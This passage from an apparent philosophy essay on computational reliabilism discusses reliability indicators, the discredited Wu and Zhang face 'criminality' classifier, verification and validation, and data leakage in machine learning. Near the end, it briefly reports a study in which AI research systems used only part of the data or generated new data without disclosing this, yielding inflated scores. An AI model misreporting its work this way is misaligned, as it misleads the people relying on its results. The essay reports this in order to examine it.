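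Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which teams often did better than humans alone but on average did not beat the better of the human and the AI. In prediction tasks they did significantly worse. Those studies tested older AI systems, and better systems could make complementarity rarer because they leave humans fewer errors to correct. A lack of complementarity is therefore weak evidence against a team.

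An unreliable AI can still belong to a fairly reliable team. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics student called Jack uses a free language model that makes plausible mistakes. Jack asks it for alternative calculations, tests unusual cases and checks the answers against textbooks, and the model sometimes corrects him. His friend Lloyd, who forgot to do the homework, has some reason to accept the result. However, Ferrario and colleagues rate the team's overall reliability as low because nobody has properly tested the model for this work.

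Lloyd relies on Jack's own record rather than the record of students in general. If the process includes every student who uses the model under the same rules, its success rate averages over careful and careless people, and the generality problem arises again for users. It also arises for believers, since a patient can misunderstand a good report from a doctor and a program.

Ferrario and colleagues also want to weigh a team's gain in accuracy against the time and effort required, and they suggest that small gains provide little justification when those requirements are high. This seems to confuse whether a process is worth the effort with whether its results are likely to be true. An extra hour of checking may be a poor use of a doctor's time, but it does not make the diagnosis less likely to be true unless fatigue leads the doctor to make mistakes.

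Such a team's success rate can be measured because its task and protocol are fixed, but much expert judgement is less regular. Baker-Hytch argues that when a belief rests on a complex body of evidence, there may be no process type that gives the right verdict. He imagines a historian who infers from chronicles, coins and a pamphlet that an ancient king freed a people from slavery. That exact combination of evidence may never recur, and a type as broad as inference to the best explanation includes much bad reasoning. A doctor who combines a program's output with a patient's history, an examination and a colleague's opinion is in a similar position.

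### What to settle before reading an indicator

A test result or a record of past success is evidence about a particular output only if it concerns the right task, population of cases, model version and user. The task determines what counts as an error. The skin program might confuse two harmless rashes and still be excellent at separating harmless conditions from cancer, so each task needs its own accuracy figure.

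A system's reliability can depend on the population even when the task stays the same. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as a success in the United States, though he also cites reports that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. He concludes that such systems may be only locally reliable. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect test, since the doctors could be wrong, but the American results were clearly not enough to show how well the system would work elsewhere.

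The version matters because reliability changes over time. Frise (2018), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that believing the weather forecast is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago. A software version number identifies part of what has changed, and an update can make an earlier test out of date. But an unchanged program can also become unreliable when the world changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, programs that had predicted demand for goods accurately began to fail because people were buying different things. Face recognition had a similar problem with masks. Durán proposes that in such cases people should suspend their judgement that the program is reliable until the old conditions return or somebody adapts it. A description of the population should therefore include a date as well as a place.

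The user has to match too. Specialists who knew when to overrule the skin program might achieve a success rate of 97.5% with it. That figure would be poor evidence of how well a patient would do using the same version at home and believing every answer.

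## What reliability indicators are and how they support a verdict

A hospital considering a diagnostic program may know the program's test results, who wrote it and what other hospitals think of it. In computational reliabilism, all of these are reliability indicators. Durán sorts indicators into types, which are categories, and tokens, which are individual occurrences within a category. In the same sense, the word "noon" contains two tokens of one type, the letter "o".

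He uses "token" loosely. He counts validation in general as a token, although strictly a token would be one validation study of one program. Only the single study is evidence, because the hospital learns nothing about an unvalidated program from the fact that validation is good practice.

### The three types

The 2026 chapter distinguishes three types of indicator:

- Technical performance covers how people specify, code, run and maintain the algorithm, and how well it then does. Its tokens include high accuracy, tolerance of changed conditions, benchmarking (comparison on a shared test), careful handling of data and errors, and the use of data unlike the training data.
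- Computer-based scientific practice covers how far people have built scientific concepts, theories, causal structures and laws into the algorithm. The tokens that Durán discusses are expert knowledge and integration with existing knowledge.
- Social construction of reliability covers how communities come to accept or reject an algorithm and its outputs. Its tokens include debates about whether results can be replicated, and checks on whether an output agrees with established scientific beliefs.

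The four sources that Durán and Formanek listed in 2018 all have a place in this scheme, and the rest is new:

| Type | Sources from 2018 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Verification and validation; robustness analysis; history of implementations | Further metrics and data practices suited to machine learning |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge | Integration with existing knowledge |
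| Social construction of reliability | None | Debate and acceptance in communities |

The boundaries between the types of indicator are not sharp. Durán also mentions formal verification under scientific practice, and sees a social side to the history of implementations. Ferrario and colleagues put stress-testing under the social type, although it sounds technical. They also let the content of each type depend on who or what carries out the process, so they can include the past success of a human-AI team. Loose boundaries do little harm unless someone counts the same evidence twice. For example, if specialists endorse a program only because it did well in a validation study, the study and the endorsement fall under different types but amount to one piece of evidence.

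Durán calls technical performance necessary but not sufficient for justification, and says the same of expert knowledge and integration. To illustrate, he returns to BenevolentAI, the system whose search led a research team to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. The system was robust and had a solid scientific basis, but a critic later warned that the drug could harm patients with weakened immune systems. Durán infers that reliability must also be assessed through social processes. The example shows that good technical and scientific indicators cannot guarantee a good result. But debate among scientists cannot guarantee one either, so by this standard all three types of indicator together would be insufficient. The debate was valuable because it identified a risk to particular patients, which a study of those patients could also have done.

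### Integration with existing knowledge

Durán also uses BenevolentAI to explain what integration adds. Besides the knowledge graph that linked baricitinib to the virus, the system draws on data from the drug industry, theories of genetics, biological models of how genes affect a drug's action, and accounts of how healthy cells become damaged.

He contrasts this system with BenevolentAI*, an imagined version that finds patterns in data without any of this knowledge. He calls this "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks that if BenevolentAI* proposed a drug for COVID-19, researchers would not be justified in believing the proposal at face value. They would first have to fit it into what was known about the disease and see some success in clinical trials.

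The real system's proposal also needed trials, since a plausible mechanism does not show that patients recover. The two proposals must therefore differ in how much reason researchers had to take them seriously before any trial, and integration can affect that. COVID-19 was new in early 2020, so nobody could have tested either system on a list of drugs already known to work against it. Success with older diseases would have been weak evidence about this one. Knowledge of how viruses enter cells gave researchers some reason to expect that BenevolentAI's search would work for a new virus, a reason they would not have had with BenevolentAI*.

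Durán's chapter puts BenevolentAI* at a "justificatory disadvantage" because it lacks these indicators. But if both systems had long records on the right kind of disease and were right equally often, a reliabilist should find this disadvantage hard to accept, because the two processes would be equally good at producing true beliefs. Integration is most useful when there is little direct evidence of success, and matters less as that evidence accumulates.

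Durán makes an exception for programs like BenevolentAI*, whose outputs can be justified if the relevant community later assesses them against a body of scientific knowledge. This is in tension with his claim that indicators of scientific practice are necessary, since the later assessment compensates for their absence. He adds that in such cases the reliability shifts from the algorithm to the people who interpret its outputs. If the process includes those people, as Schmidt and Blatt argue, this shift is no reason to consider the process less reliable.

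There is also the question of how researchers recognise integration. They can learn what knowledge BenevolentAI contains from its knowledge graphs, but the same chapter earlier presents these graphs as a way of making the system transparent. The indicator is therefore external only in that nobody has to trace a particular output through the program.

### A classifier of faces

Durán's main example of data analysis without such knowledge is the neural network that sorted ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) reprint their original paper and answer its critics. They used 1,856 photos of Chinese men. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) quotes their description of the photos' sources. A web-searching program collected 1,126 photos of men with various occupations,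 who served as the non-criminals. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose photos the Chinese police had published, and a city police department supplied the remaining photos in confidence.

Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier on these photos, and the neural network did best. Its AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.954, which Durán mistakes for the share of faces it classified correctly. This kind of classifier gives each photo a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a verdict. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank the photos.

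A network's AUC and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a network scores two criminals 0.4 and 0.3 and two non-criminals 0.2 and 0.1. Every criminal ranks above every non-criminal, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But if the cutoff is 0.5, the network classifies all four men as non-criminals, so its accuracy is only 50%.

Bowyer and colleagues report that the network was 89.51% accurate. Someone who called every photo non-criminal would have correctly labeled 1,126 of the 1,856 photos, or 61%.

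How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of criminals among the people tested. Wu and Zhang say that the network flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the non-criminals. In their sample, about 89% of the men it flagged belonged to the criminal group. But they put China's crime rate at 0.36%. Out of 100,000 men with that share of criminals, the network would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and nearly 7,000 of the others, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals.

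They made this calculation to calm critics who feared the technology, and they oppose any practical use of it. A crime rate is not quite the same as the share of men who have committed crimes, but any low share would have a similar effect. A reliabilist can therefore say that no one would be justified in believing that a flagged man from the general population is a criminal. The reliabilist can reach this verdict by taking the error rates at face value, without drawing on criminology.

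### Durán's case against relying on accuracy

Durán rejects the classifier for other reasons. He points out that an accurate model can be fundamentally wrong. Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets well but misdescribed how they move. He also argues that developers can manufacture accuracy by selecting the data and tuning the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers in a network.

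The comparison with Ptolemy proves less than he wants. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's model to predict where Mars would appear next month could be justified by the model's past success, even if the astronomer had false beliefs about why Mars moved. A verdict on a face is like that prediction and could be justified in the same way. The comparison works better against what Wu and Zhang call a "law of normality", that the faces of law-abiding people resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do, because high accuracy in sorting one set of photos does not establish a law.

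The worry about manufactured accuracy is reasonable, because if developers try many settings and report the best result, that result will tend to be too high. However, the usual remedy still relies on accuracy and measures it better, by testing the finished program on new data that played no part in those choices.

Durán also accuses Wu and Zhang of circular reasoning. He argues that they appeal to the network's inner functions and properties when they cite the AUC, and that it is circular to justify an output by the same functions that computed it. He therefore treats their defence as an example of transparency and its limits.

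But the AUC is not part of the network. It can be calculated by comparing the network's scores with labels that people have given the photos, without knowing anything about the network's layers. Later in the chapter, Durán counts the same sort of comparison, which he calls validation, as an external indicator. His example is a program that predicts how a patient's disease will progress, whose predictions researchers compare with the records of earlier patients. He also lists validation among the indicators in the face classifier's favour. If comparing predictions with records is external evidence for the disease program, then comparing scores with labels is external evidence for the face classifier too, and is not circular.

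In the 2023 manuscript, Durán says more bluntly that, given only accuracy and transparency, Wu and Zhang are as justified in believing that a photo shows a criminal as in believing that it shows a non-criminal. That would not follow if the labels were correct and the photos fairly chosen, because the network's verdict would then clearly support one answer over the other. But a comparison with labels cannot show that the labels are correct or explain why the network agrees with them.

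### What was wrong with the photos and labels

Bowyer and colleagues focus on where the photos came from. All the "criminal" photos came from the police and all the "non-criminal" ones from the internet. If photos from these sources differed in any consistent way, such as lighting or image processing, the difference would match the labels perfectly, and the network could use it to classify the photos without learning anything about criminals. To illustrate this problem, they showed that a simple classifier could accurately tell 1,721 police mugshots from 1,721 photos in a public collection of faces.

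Wu and Zhang reply that they used only the face portion of each photo and took steps to stop the network from picking up differences between cameras or traces of image compression. They also say that the police photos were ordinary government ID portraits, not mugshots, but that organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken most of the other photos for their websites. Some critics thought the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces, and the study had not controlled for such small differences in expression. It also had not controlled for socioeconomic status, and Wu and Zhang expect the classifiers would have done worse if it had.

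Their experiment with random labels does not settle the matter. It tested whether the classifiers had been overfitting, which means learning accidental details of a sample that do not carry over to new cases. The retrained classifiers did no better than chance.

The network's failure with random labels is good evidence that the original result was not an accident of a flexible program and a small sample. But it doesn't show that the network had learned something about criminals, because random labels are unrelated both to criminality and to where a photo came from. A network that had originally recognised only the source of each photo would fail this test in the same way.

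The labels were also flawed. The 330 wanted suspects were not necessarily guilty, and Wu and Zhang concede that it was "a serious oversight" to treat a court conviction as the truth about a person. Bowyer and colleagues think no better labels exist. They imagine five photos of one person: before any thought of crime, after forming a plan, after carrying it out, in prison, and after release. Whoever labels the photos must decide where "criminal" begins, and each choice implies something hard to believe, such as that a conviction changes a person's face. The law also varies. In the United States, the same marijuana use may be legal under state law and illegal under federal law.

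Vandenburgh (2023) argues from problems of this kind that a high proportion of correct outputs is not enough for trust, because a model may rely on the wrong features or do worse in another context. He argues that users must be in a position to know that an output is correct, which requires the algorithm to use the right features and work well across counterfactual scenarios. Someone who defines reliability as a propensity can accept much of this. If the network had learned to recognise police photos, it would fail when all the photos came from the police, and the AUC of 0.954 would not have measured its reliability as a detector of criminals.

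None of these objections depends on the fault that Durán stresses, which is that the network contains no criminology. Adding some might not have helped. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso believed in born criminals, and a network built on his ideas would have been integrated with a body of criminological theory and still have been useless. The critics needed enough knowledge of photography, policing and law to judge the test, and people can apply such knowledge to a program that contains none of it.

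### How indicators combine

Durán holds that indicators come in degrees and that none is decisive by itself. An indicator's weight depends on the context, the goals and values at stake, and the habits of the community that builds and uses the algorithm. In 2018, Durán and Formanek roughly ranked the indicators but gave no measure of their strength. They considered expert knowledge alone a rather weak source for most simulations, since it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger because they rely on mathematics. Durán and Jongsma later gave expert knowledge the most weight in medicine.

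Probability theory offers one way to make such weights precise. Suppose that 80% of reliable programs pass a certain test and only 20% of unreliable ones do. Passing it then favours reliability by 4 to 1. To combine independent indicators, one multiplies:

odds after = odds before × strength of indicator A × strength of indicator B

A hospital that starts with even odds that a program is reliable should raise them to 4 to 1 after the program passes the test, a probability of 80%. Suppose a review by outside specialists also favours reliability by 4 to 1. If the two indicators are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. Independence here means that among reliable programs, those that passed the test are no more likely than the others to get a good review, and that the same is true among unreliable programs.

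But the specialists may have only read the test report and approved every program that had passed. In that case, their approval adds no information, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If they examined the programs themselves but the test results swayed them, they might approve 80% of the reliable programs that had passed and 40% of the unreliable ones. Their approval would then double the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

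These figures show how likely it is that the program is reliable, not how often it is right. If the hospital calls a program reliable when it is right at least nine times in ten, odds of 16 to 1 mean the hospital can be 94% sure that the program meets that standard.

The face study shows how easily people can mistake repetition for independent support. Wu and Zhang took the consistent results of their four classifiers as evidence that inferring criminality from faces is valid. But all four had learned from the same photos, so a difference between police and internet photos could have skewed the results of all four. Durán mentions that Wu and Zhang also changed the network's architecture and retrained it, with equally good results, but they still used the same photos.

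A flaw of this kind can remove the support that other indicators seemed to give a program. If two tests used the same faulty data, discovering the fault means that neither test is evidence of reliability any longer, and odds of 16 to 1 return to their starting value. A hospital that merely counted two indicators in favour and one against would reach the wrong verdict.

The verdict also depends on the starting odds. Even odds are generous for the claim that a program can recognise criminals by their faces. If someone starts at 1 to 100 against, two independent indicators of strength 4 raise the odds only to 16 to 100, a probability of about 14%. Established knowledge can therefore affect the verdict through the starting odds, even when nobody has built it into the program. Anyone who uses it this way must not also count it as a separate indicator.

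### What Durán leaves open

Durán offers no such calculation. He acknowledges that he has no complete answer to which indicators are relevant and available, what to do when they conflict, or how to order or weight them. He says that his lists may be incomplete and that some indicators may be misplaced or need replacing. Some indicators are hard to measure, and people may lack access to others. He also says that the chapter falls short in identifying indicators for specific cases, and refers readers to separate work on medicine, forensic science and computer vision. He can accept that some readers will want these problems solved before they adopt the view.

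The most serious gap for anyone who has to reach a verdict is the lack of guidance on conflicts between indicators. In the face study, the technical results favoured the classifier and established science counted against it. That conflict was easy to resolve because the technical results were faulty. A harder case would be a program that predicts heart attacks very well in a careful trial, although cardiologists can see no reason why its predictions should work. The three types of indicator give the hospital a list of things to check but no way to decide whether the trial outweighs the cardiologists' doubts.

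Schmidt and Blatt add that the four sources from 2018 need adapting to the people who will use a system or bear its consequences. Few of those people could carry out a validation study or judge one. They also say the sources become problematic if someone may deliberately attack the system. A program can do very well on ordinary cases and still fail on inputs designed to fool it, so favourable indicators from ordinary use are weak evidence of its reliability under attack.

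### How an indicator supports belief in an output

Even if the weights were agreed, it would still be unclear why an indicator supports anything. Alvarado raises three challenges for computational reliabilism. The first concerns "warrant transmission and reliability-crediting properties", and the other two concern an algorithm's internal features and opacity about errors. Warrant is, roughly, what entitles a person to a belief. Suppose excellent statisticians review a diagnostic program and approve it. Their training warrants many of their beliefs about statistics, but it is less obvious how it could help to warrant a doctor's belief that a particular patient has measles. For it to do so, something about the review must count in favour of the program, and that support must extend to the program's output.

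The same gap exists for simpler instruments. Someone can have good reason to trust the laws of optics but little reason to trust a particular telescope, because its maker may have ground the lens badly.

Durán declines to say what the reliability-conferring property is or how it works, but he insists there is nothing "spooky" about it. He compares an algorithm to a microscope. People trust microscopes because their makers use the laws of optics to design and calibrate them, because observers know what they are looking at, and because a scientific community can judge claims about what someone has seen. He thinks reliability indicators play similar roles for algorithms.

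The comparison makes it plausible that very different things can support trust in one instrument. But it is an incomplete answer to Alvarado, because it doesn't explain how the things it lists support trust in the microscope. Optics provides much of that explanation by showing why a well-made lens gives a faithful image. People usually have no comparable theory of why the outputs of a neural network trained on medical records should be true. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically novel. If that is right, comparisons with familiar instruments may not help much in understanding those principles.

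There is a better reply if indicators are evidence of reliability rather than part of it. An indicator then needs no special property. It supports the claim that a program is reliable to the extent that it occurs more often with reliable programs than with unreliable ones. Warrant also doesn't have to be transmitted from the statisticians to the patient. If the program is reliable for patients of this kind, its reliability justifies the doctor's belief about measles. The statisticians' review gives the doctor second-order justification, which is a reason to think that the program is reliable. If indicators are instead part of reliability, this reply fails, and someone has to explain how a favourable review could make a program reliable.

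The reply requires somebody to find out how strong each indicator is. If specialists approve 80% of reliable programs but also 60% of unreliable ones, their approval favours reliability by only 4 to 3. If they approve every program they see, their approval provides no support, however distinguished they are.

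## Verification and validation

Verification and validation are the first reasons Durán and Formanek list for calling a simulation reliable. Engineers have studied these methods for decades, so much more is known about when they work than about, say, how often expert reviewers go wrong. Durán and Formanek take their definitions from *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003). Verification means determining that a program accurately represents its developer's description of a model and the solution to that model. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses.

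In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, Roy describes verification as solving the chosen equations correctly and validation as choosing the correct equations. For example, a program that correctly solves the equations for an epidemic in which nobody recovers would pass verification but fail validation for almost any real disease.

### Checking a program against its equations

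Verification has two parts. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program and its methods of calculation. Calculation verification, which many engineers call solution verification, estimates the numerical error in a particular run. Even a flawless program produces these errors, because a computer has to break continuous change into small steps.

Suppose an outbreak starts with 1,000 cases and grows continuously at a rate of 100% a week. The exact number after one week is 1,000 × *e*, or about 2,718. A program approximates this by moving forward in steps of *h* weeks and multiplying the number of cases by 1 + *h* + *h*²/2 at each step. This is a second-order method, which means that its error shrinks roughly in proportion to *h*². Halving the step should therefore cut the error by about four. Now suppose that a programmer forgets to divide *h*² by 2. The errors after one week are:

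| Length of step | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 weeks | 4.20 cases | 121.14 cases |
| 0.05 weeks | 1.09 cases | 64.26 cases |
| 0.025 weeks | 0.28 cases | 33.06 cases |

Each halving divides the correct program's error by about 3.9 and the faulty program's by about 1.9. Engineers call the base-2 logarithm of this factor the observed order of accuracy. At the last halving, it is 1.97 for the correct program and 0.96 for the faulty one.

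The faulty program still approaches the right answer as the steps get shorter, and with the shortest steps its result is only 1.2% too high. An epidemiologist looking at that result would probably miss the error. For this reason, Roy ranks expert judgement as the least rigorous test of code and the order of accuracy as the most rigorous. Measuring the size of the error and checking only that it shrinks rank in between.

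This test requires an exact solution, but the equations in most serious simulations have no known one. Engineers therefore choose a solution first, work out what extra terms would make it solve a modified version of the equations, and check whether the program finds it. Oberkampf and colleagues describe a study in which Knupp and Salari tried this method on 21 coding mistakes. It detected every mistake that stopped the program from solving the equations correctly, though it cannot detect mistakes that only make a program slow.

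In calculation verification, engineers don't know the exact answer, since the run is meant to find it, but they can compare runs at different resolutions. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, gives the example of air entering a supersonic inlet. The program divides the space into a grid and calculates the pressure recovery, a measure of how much pressure the air keeps. On three grids, each twice as fine as the last, the results were 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The first change was about 3.4 times as large as the second, which gives an observed order of 1.79, against a theoretical order of 2. Extending the pattern to a spacing of zero gives 0.97130 as an estimate of the exact solution to the equations, though a real inlet might behave differently.

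Many scientific programs have never had such careful checks. Oberkampf and colleagues cite a seven-year study by Les Hatton of more than 100 programs from 40 application areas, all in regular use. Hatton concluded that the results of many such programs deserve as much disbelief as an unconfirmed physical experiment.

### What testing and proof leave open

The philosopher John Symons and the software engineer Jack Horner argued in 2014 that typical software has too many paths for anyone to test them all within a human timescale. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

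Durán and Formanek note that Symons and Horner still think people can trust software. Reliabilism helps explain why, because a fair sample of the relevant cases can be good evidence that a program is usually right. But the sample provides little evidence about paths that the program rarely takes.

A mathematical proof can cover every path through a program at once. But the philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that such a proof applies only to the program as an abstract object. The behaviour of a physical machine running the program also depends on the chips and other software, and only experience can show that these work. Fetzer is right that a proof cannot guarantee a machine's behaviour, but a reliabilist does not need a guarantee. A proof that removes one source of error still makes correct results more likely.

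Oberkampf and colleagues compare verification to building a legal case, because it involves accumulating evidence that a program has no apparent mistakes. They contrast this with the view that verification can be completed for a fixed version of the code, like the proof of a theorem. On either view, a change to the code requires further verification.

Durán and Formanek are only partly right that verification and validation are strong because they rely on mathematics. We can derive mathematically that the error of a second-order method should fall by a factor of four when the grid spacing is halved, but somebody has to run the program to find out whether it does. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore call this kind of verification "fundamentally empirical", and it is strong in the same way as a good experiment that tests a precise prediction.

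### Comparing results with the world

Durán and Formanek quote a 2008 account by Oberkampf and Trucano that divides validation into three tasks: comparing a model's results with measurements, extending the comparison to the conditions of intended use, and deciding whether the estimated accuracy is good enough.

Suppose a team compares an epidemic simulation with records from towns of up to 200,000 people and finds that it predicts the peak number of cases to within 8%. A health authority wants to use the simulation in a city of three million, for which there are no records. People in the city may travel and mix differently, so the team must estimate how much larger the error could be there. The authority must then decide how large an error it can accept. For ordering hospital beds, it might tolerate an error of 15% but not 40%.

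In their 2003 report, Oberkampf and colleagues limited validation to measuring agreement and excluded the judgment of whether that agreement is sufficient. This separation is useful in practice because the measured error is the same for every user of the simulation, but users may need different levels of accuracy.

Extending the comparison to new cases is usually the hardest part. Oberkampf and colleagues describe validation results as historical statements that a model achieved a certain accuracy on certain problems. Any claim about a new case is an inference from those results. The inference can be strong where scientists understand the physics well, as with smooth flow, but is usually weak for cases such as turbulent burning gas. Oberkampf and colleagues know of no general way to measure how close a new case is to the validated ones. Buijsman faces the same difficulty when he asks which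 inputs are similar enough to count towards a system's reliability.

Roy and Oberkampf (2011) offer a partial remedy in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*. They measure the disagreement between model and experiment wherever data exist, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve to conditions where data are missing. They then include this estimated disagreement in the prediction's uncertainty range. This avoids assuming that the model stays as accurate as it was in the laboratory, but it still assumes that the disagreement will keep changing in the same way, which is doubtful if some new process takes over.

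A simulation can also match the data by accident. If the equations overstate the spread of a disease by 10% and overly long time steps understate it by about as much, the simulation will match the records. Shortening the steps will then reduce the numerical error but make the match worse. Because errors can cancel in this way, Oberkampf and colleagues treat verification as the first step of validation.

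The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that researchers can always separate verification from validation. Scientists often adjust uncertain parameters until a simulation fits the data, and the adjustment may compensate for a numerical error. Refining the grid can also change what the simulation shows. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of turbine blades, where small whirls of air appear behind the blades only when the grid is fine enough. In such cases, a match with measurements supports the equations and the solution method together, but doesn't show that either is right by itself.

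A reliabilist can accept this, since a belief based on the output depends on the whole combination. The philosopher Margaret Morrison agrees with Winsberg that the line between verification and validation is blurred, and she considers validation more important. Her view is reasonable when the simulation will be used on cases like those already checked. Verification matters more for other cases, because two errors that cancel out in a simulation of a small town may not cancel out in one of a large city.

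### What changes with machine learning

A network that detects cancer in scans has no equations to check it against, because nobody has written down which patterns of pixels amount to cancer. Durán and Formanek's version of the definition of verification, in which a program represents an "underlying mathematical model", therefore leaves little to verify. The original wording, which refers to the developer's description, is more useful because developers can describe what the training program should do and check that it does so. They can also check that each scan has kept its correct label and that no patient appears in both the training data and the test data.

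It is also possible to prove limits on how some networks behave. For example, a proof might show that changing the pixels of a given scan by less than a certain amount would not alter the network's answer. This rules out one kind of instability, but the answer could still be wrong.

Most of the evidence must therefore come from validation. Researchers usually hold out part of the data during training and test the finished model on it. In external validation, they test it on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital. Durán says that validation gives a fair sense of how well an algorithm will generalise to new data. How fair a sense it gives depends on where the new data come from. The builders of a flow simulation can appeal to the laws of physics to argue that it will work under new conditions, but the developers of a network can often appeal only to the similarity between the new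 cases and the old.

### Checking an output instead of a process

When an output can be checked directly, the reliability of the program that produced it matters much less. In 2026, AI systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures, and some of the proofs came in a form that a proof checker could test. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even if 99 of a model's 100 attempts at a proof were wrong, a mathematician would be justified in believing the theorem if the other attempt passed the check. The mathematician has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, but does not have to trust the model.

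Most predictions can't be checked when they are made. If a program predicts that a patient will develop cancer within five years, nobody can confirm this today, and waiting to find out would defeat the purpose. The doctor has to rely on how well the program has done with other patients. Many outputs fall between these extremes. Researchers can test a proposed drug in a trial, for example, but this takes far more time and money than running a proof checker.

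Durán's 2026 definition can allow for this if the reliable system it requires is the model together with the checker, because that combination almost never passes a false theorem.

### Data leakage

A held-out test is misleading if the model has had information about the answers that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call this data leakage. They define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types, the simplest of which is testing a model on its training data. In another, the model uses information it should not have, as when researchers predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A third arises when images of the same patient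 appear in both training and test data, although the researchers claim that the model can make predictions about new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 studies. These totals do not show how common leakage is across science, since the list contains only papers that reported errors. Some individual reviews, however, found high rates. One in law found problems in 156 of the 171 studies it examined, and van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025, cited in *scicode-lint*, 2026) found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis.

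Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on civil war prediction in detail. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a much older method. All of those papers contained leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them just by reading the papers.

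Two experiments from 2026 measured how much different kinds of leakage matter. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 pairs of tests on eight datasets, each pair identical except that one version had a deliberate leak. The outcome was the AUC, the measure of ranking that Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier, here counted on a scale of 100 points. The leaks had these average effects:

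- Replacing categories with averages of the outcome, calculated partly from test answers, raised the score by 2.42 points.
- Using the test answers to help choose the model's inputs raised it by 1.93 points.
- Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised it by 1.52 points.
- Using the test cases, but not their answers, to rescale the data or fill in missing values made almost no difference.

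Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar pattern across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling with the full data changed the AUC by at most half a point. Reporting the best of several models tried on the test data raised it by about 4 points, and reporting the best of several random starting points raised it by about 4.5.

The number of studies with leakage is a poor guide to the damage it does. A gain of two points makes little difference to a program far above the required standard, but it could lift a borderline program above it. The effects can also be much larger than these averages. In Sharma's experiment, the first kind of leak added 5.87 points when each category had only about two cases. Neither experiment establishes how much harm comes from putting the same patient's scans in both the training and test sets, which may be one of the more serious forms of leakage in medicine.

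Repeated use of one test could have a similar effect on a whole field. Roth cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores, but Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. Either way, the old scores overstated how well the models would do on new photographs.

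Automated research may make such errors harder to notice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. The test data contained deliberate errors in 20% or 30% of the labels, so a model that had learned the true rule should have scored about 80% or 70%. Some reported scores were higher. In some cases, one system had used only part of the data or generated new data without mentioning it in the finished paper. Another system, the AI Scientist v2, showed none of the kinds of leakage the study looked for.

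### When a model moves to another hospital

A test can be free of such mistakes and still be a poor guide to how a program will perform elsewhere. Epic, a company that sells software for patient records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

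Epic disputed the findings, and part of the gap may reflect different definitions of sepsis. In 2022 the company released a revised model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This was sensible, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so one hospital's results are only indirect evidence about another's.

Sometimes the cause is in the data. Kapoor and Narayanan describe models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's images and did worse on another's, because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced the images. They count this as leakage if the researchers claimed the model would work in general. If the researchers claimed only that it worked at the first hospital, the test was sound, but using the model elsewhere without a new test would be a mistake.

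### Tests that a model has seen or can recognise

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many test questions are published. A model that has trained on a question and its answer may get it right without being able to solve similar problems. To measure this effect, researchers reword familiar questions or write new ones. Scores have often fallen, but this may be because the new questions are harder, as with ImageNet. Some organisations now keep their questions private, which protects the test but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the questions' quality.

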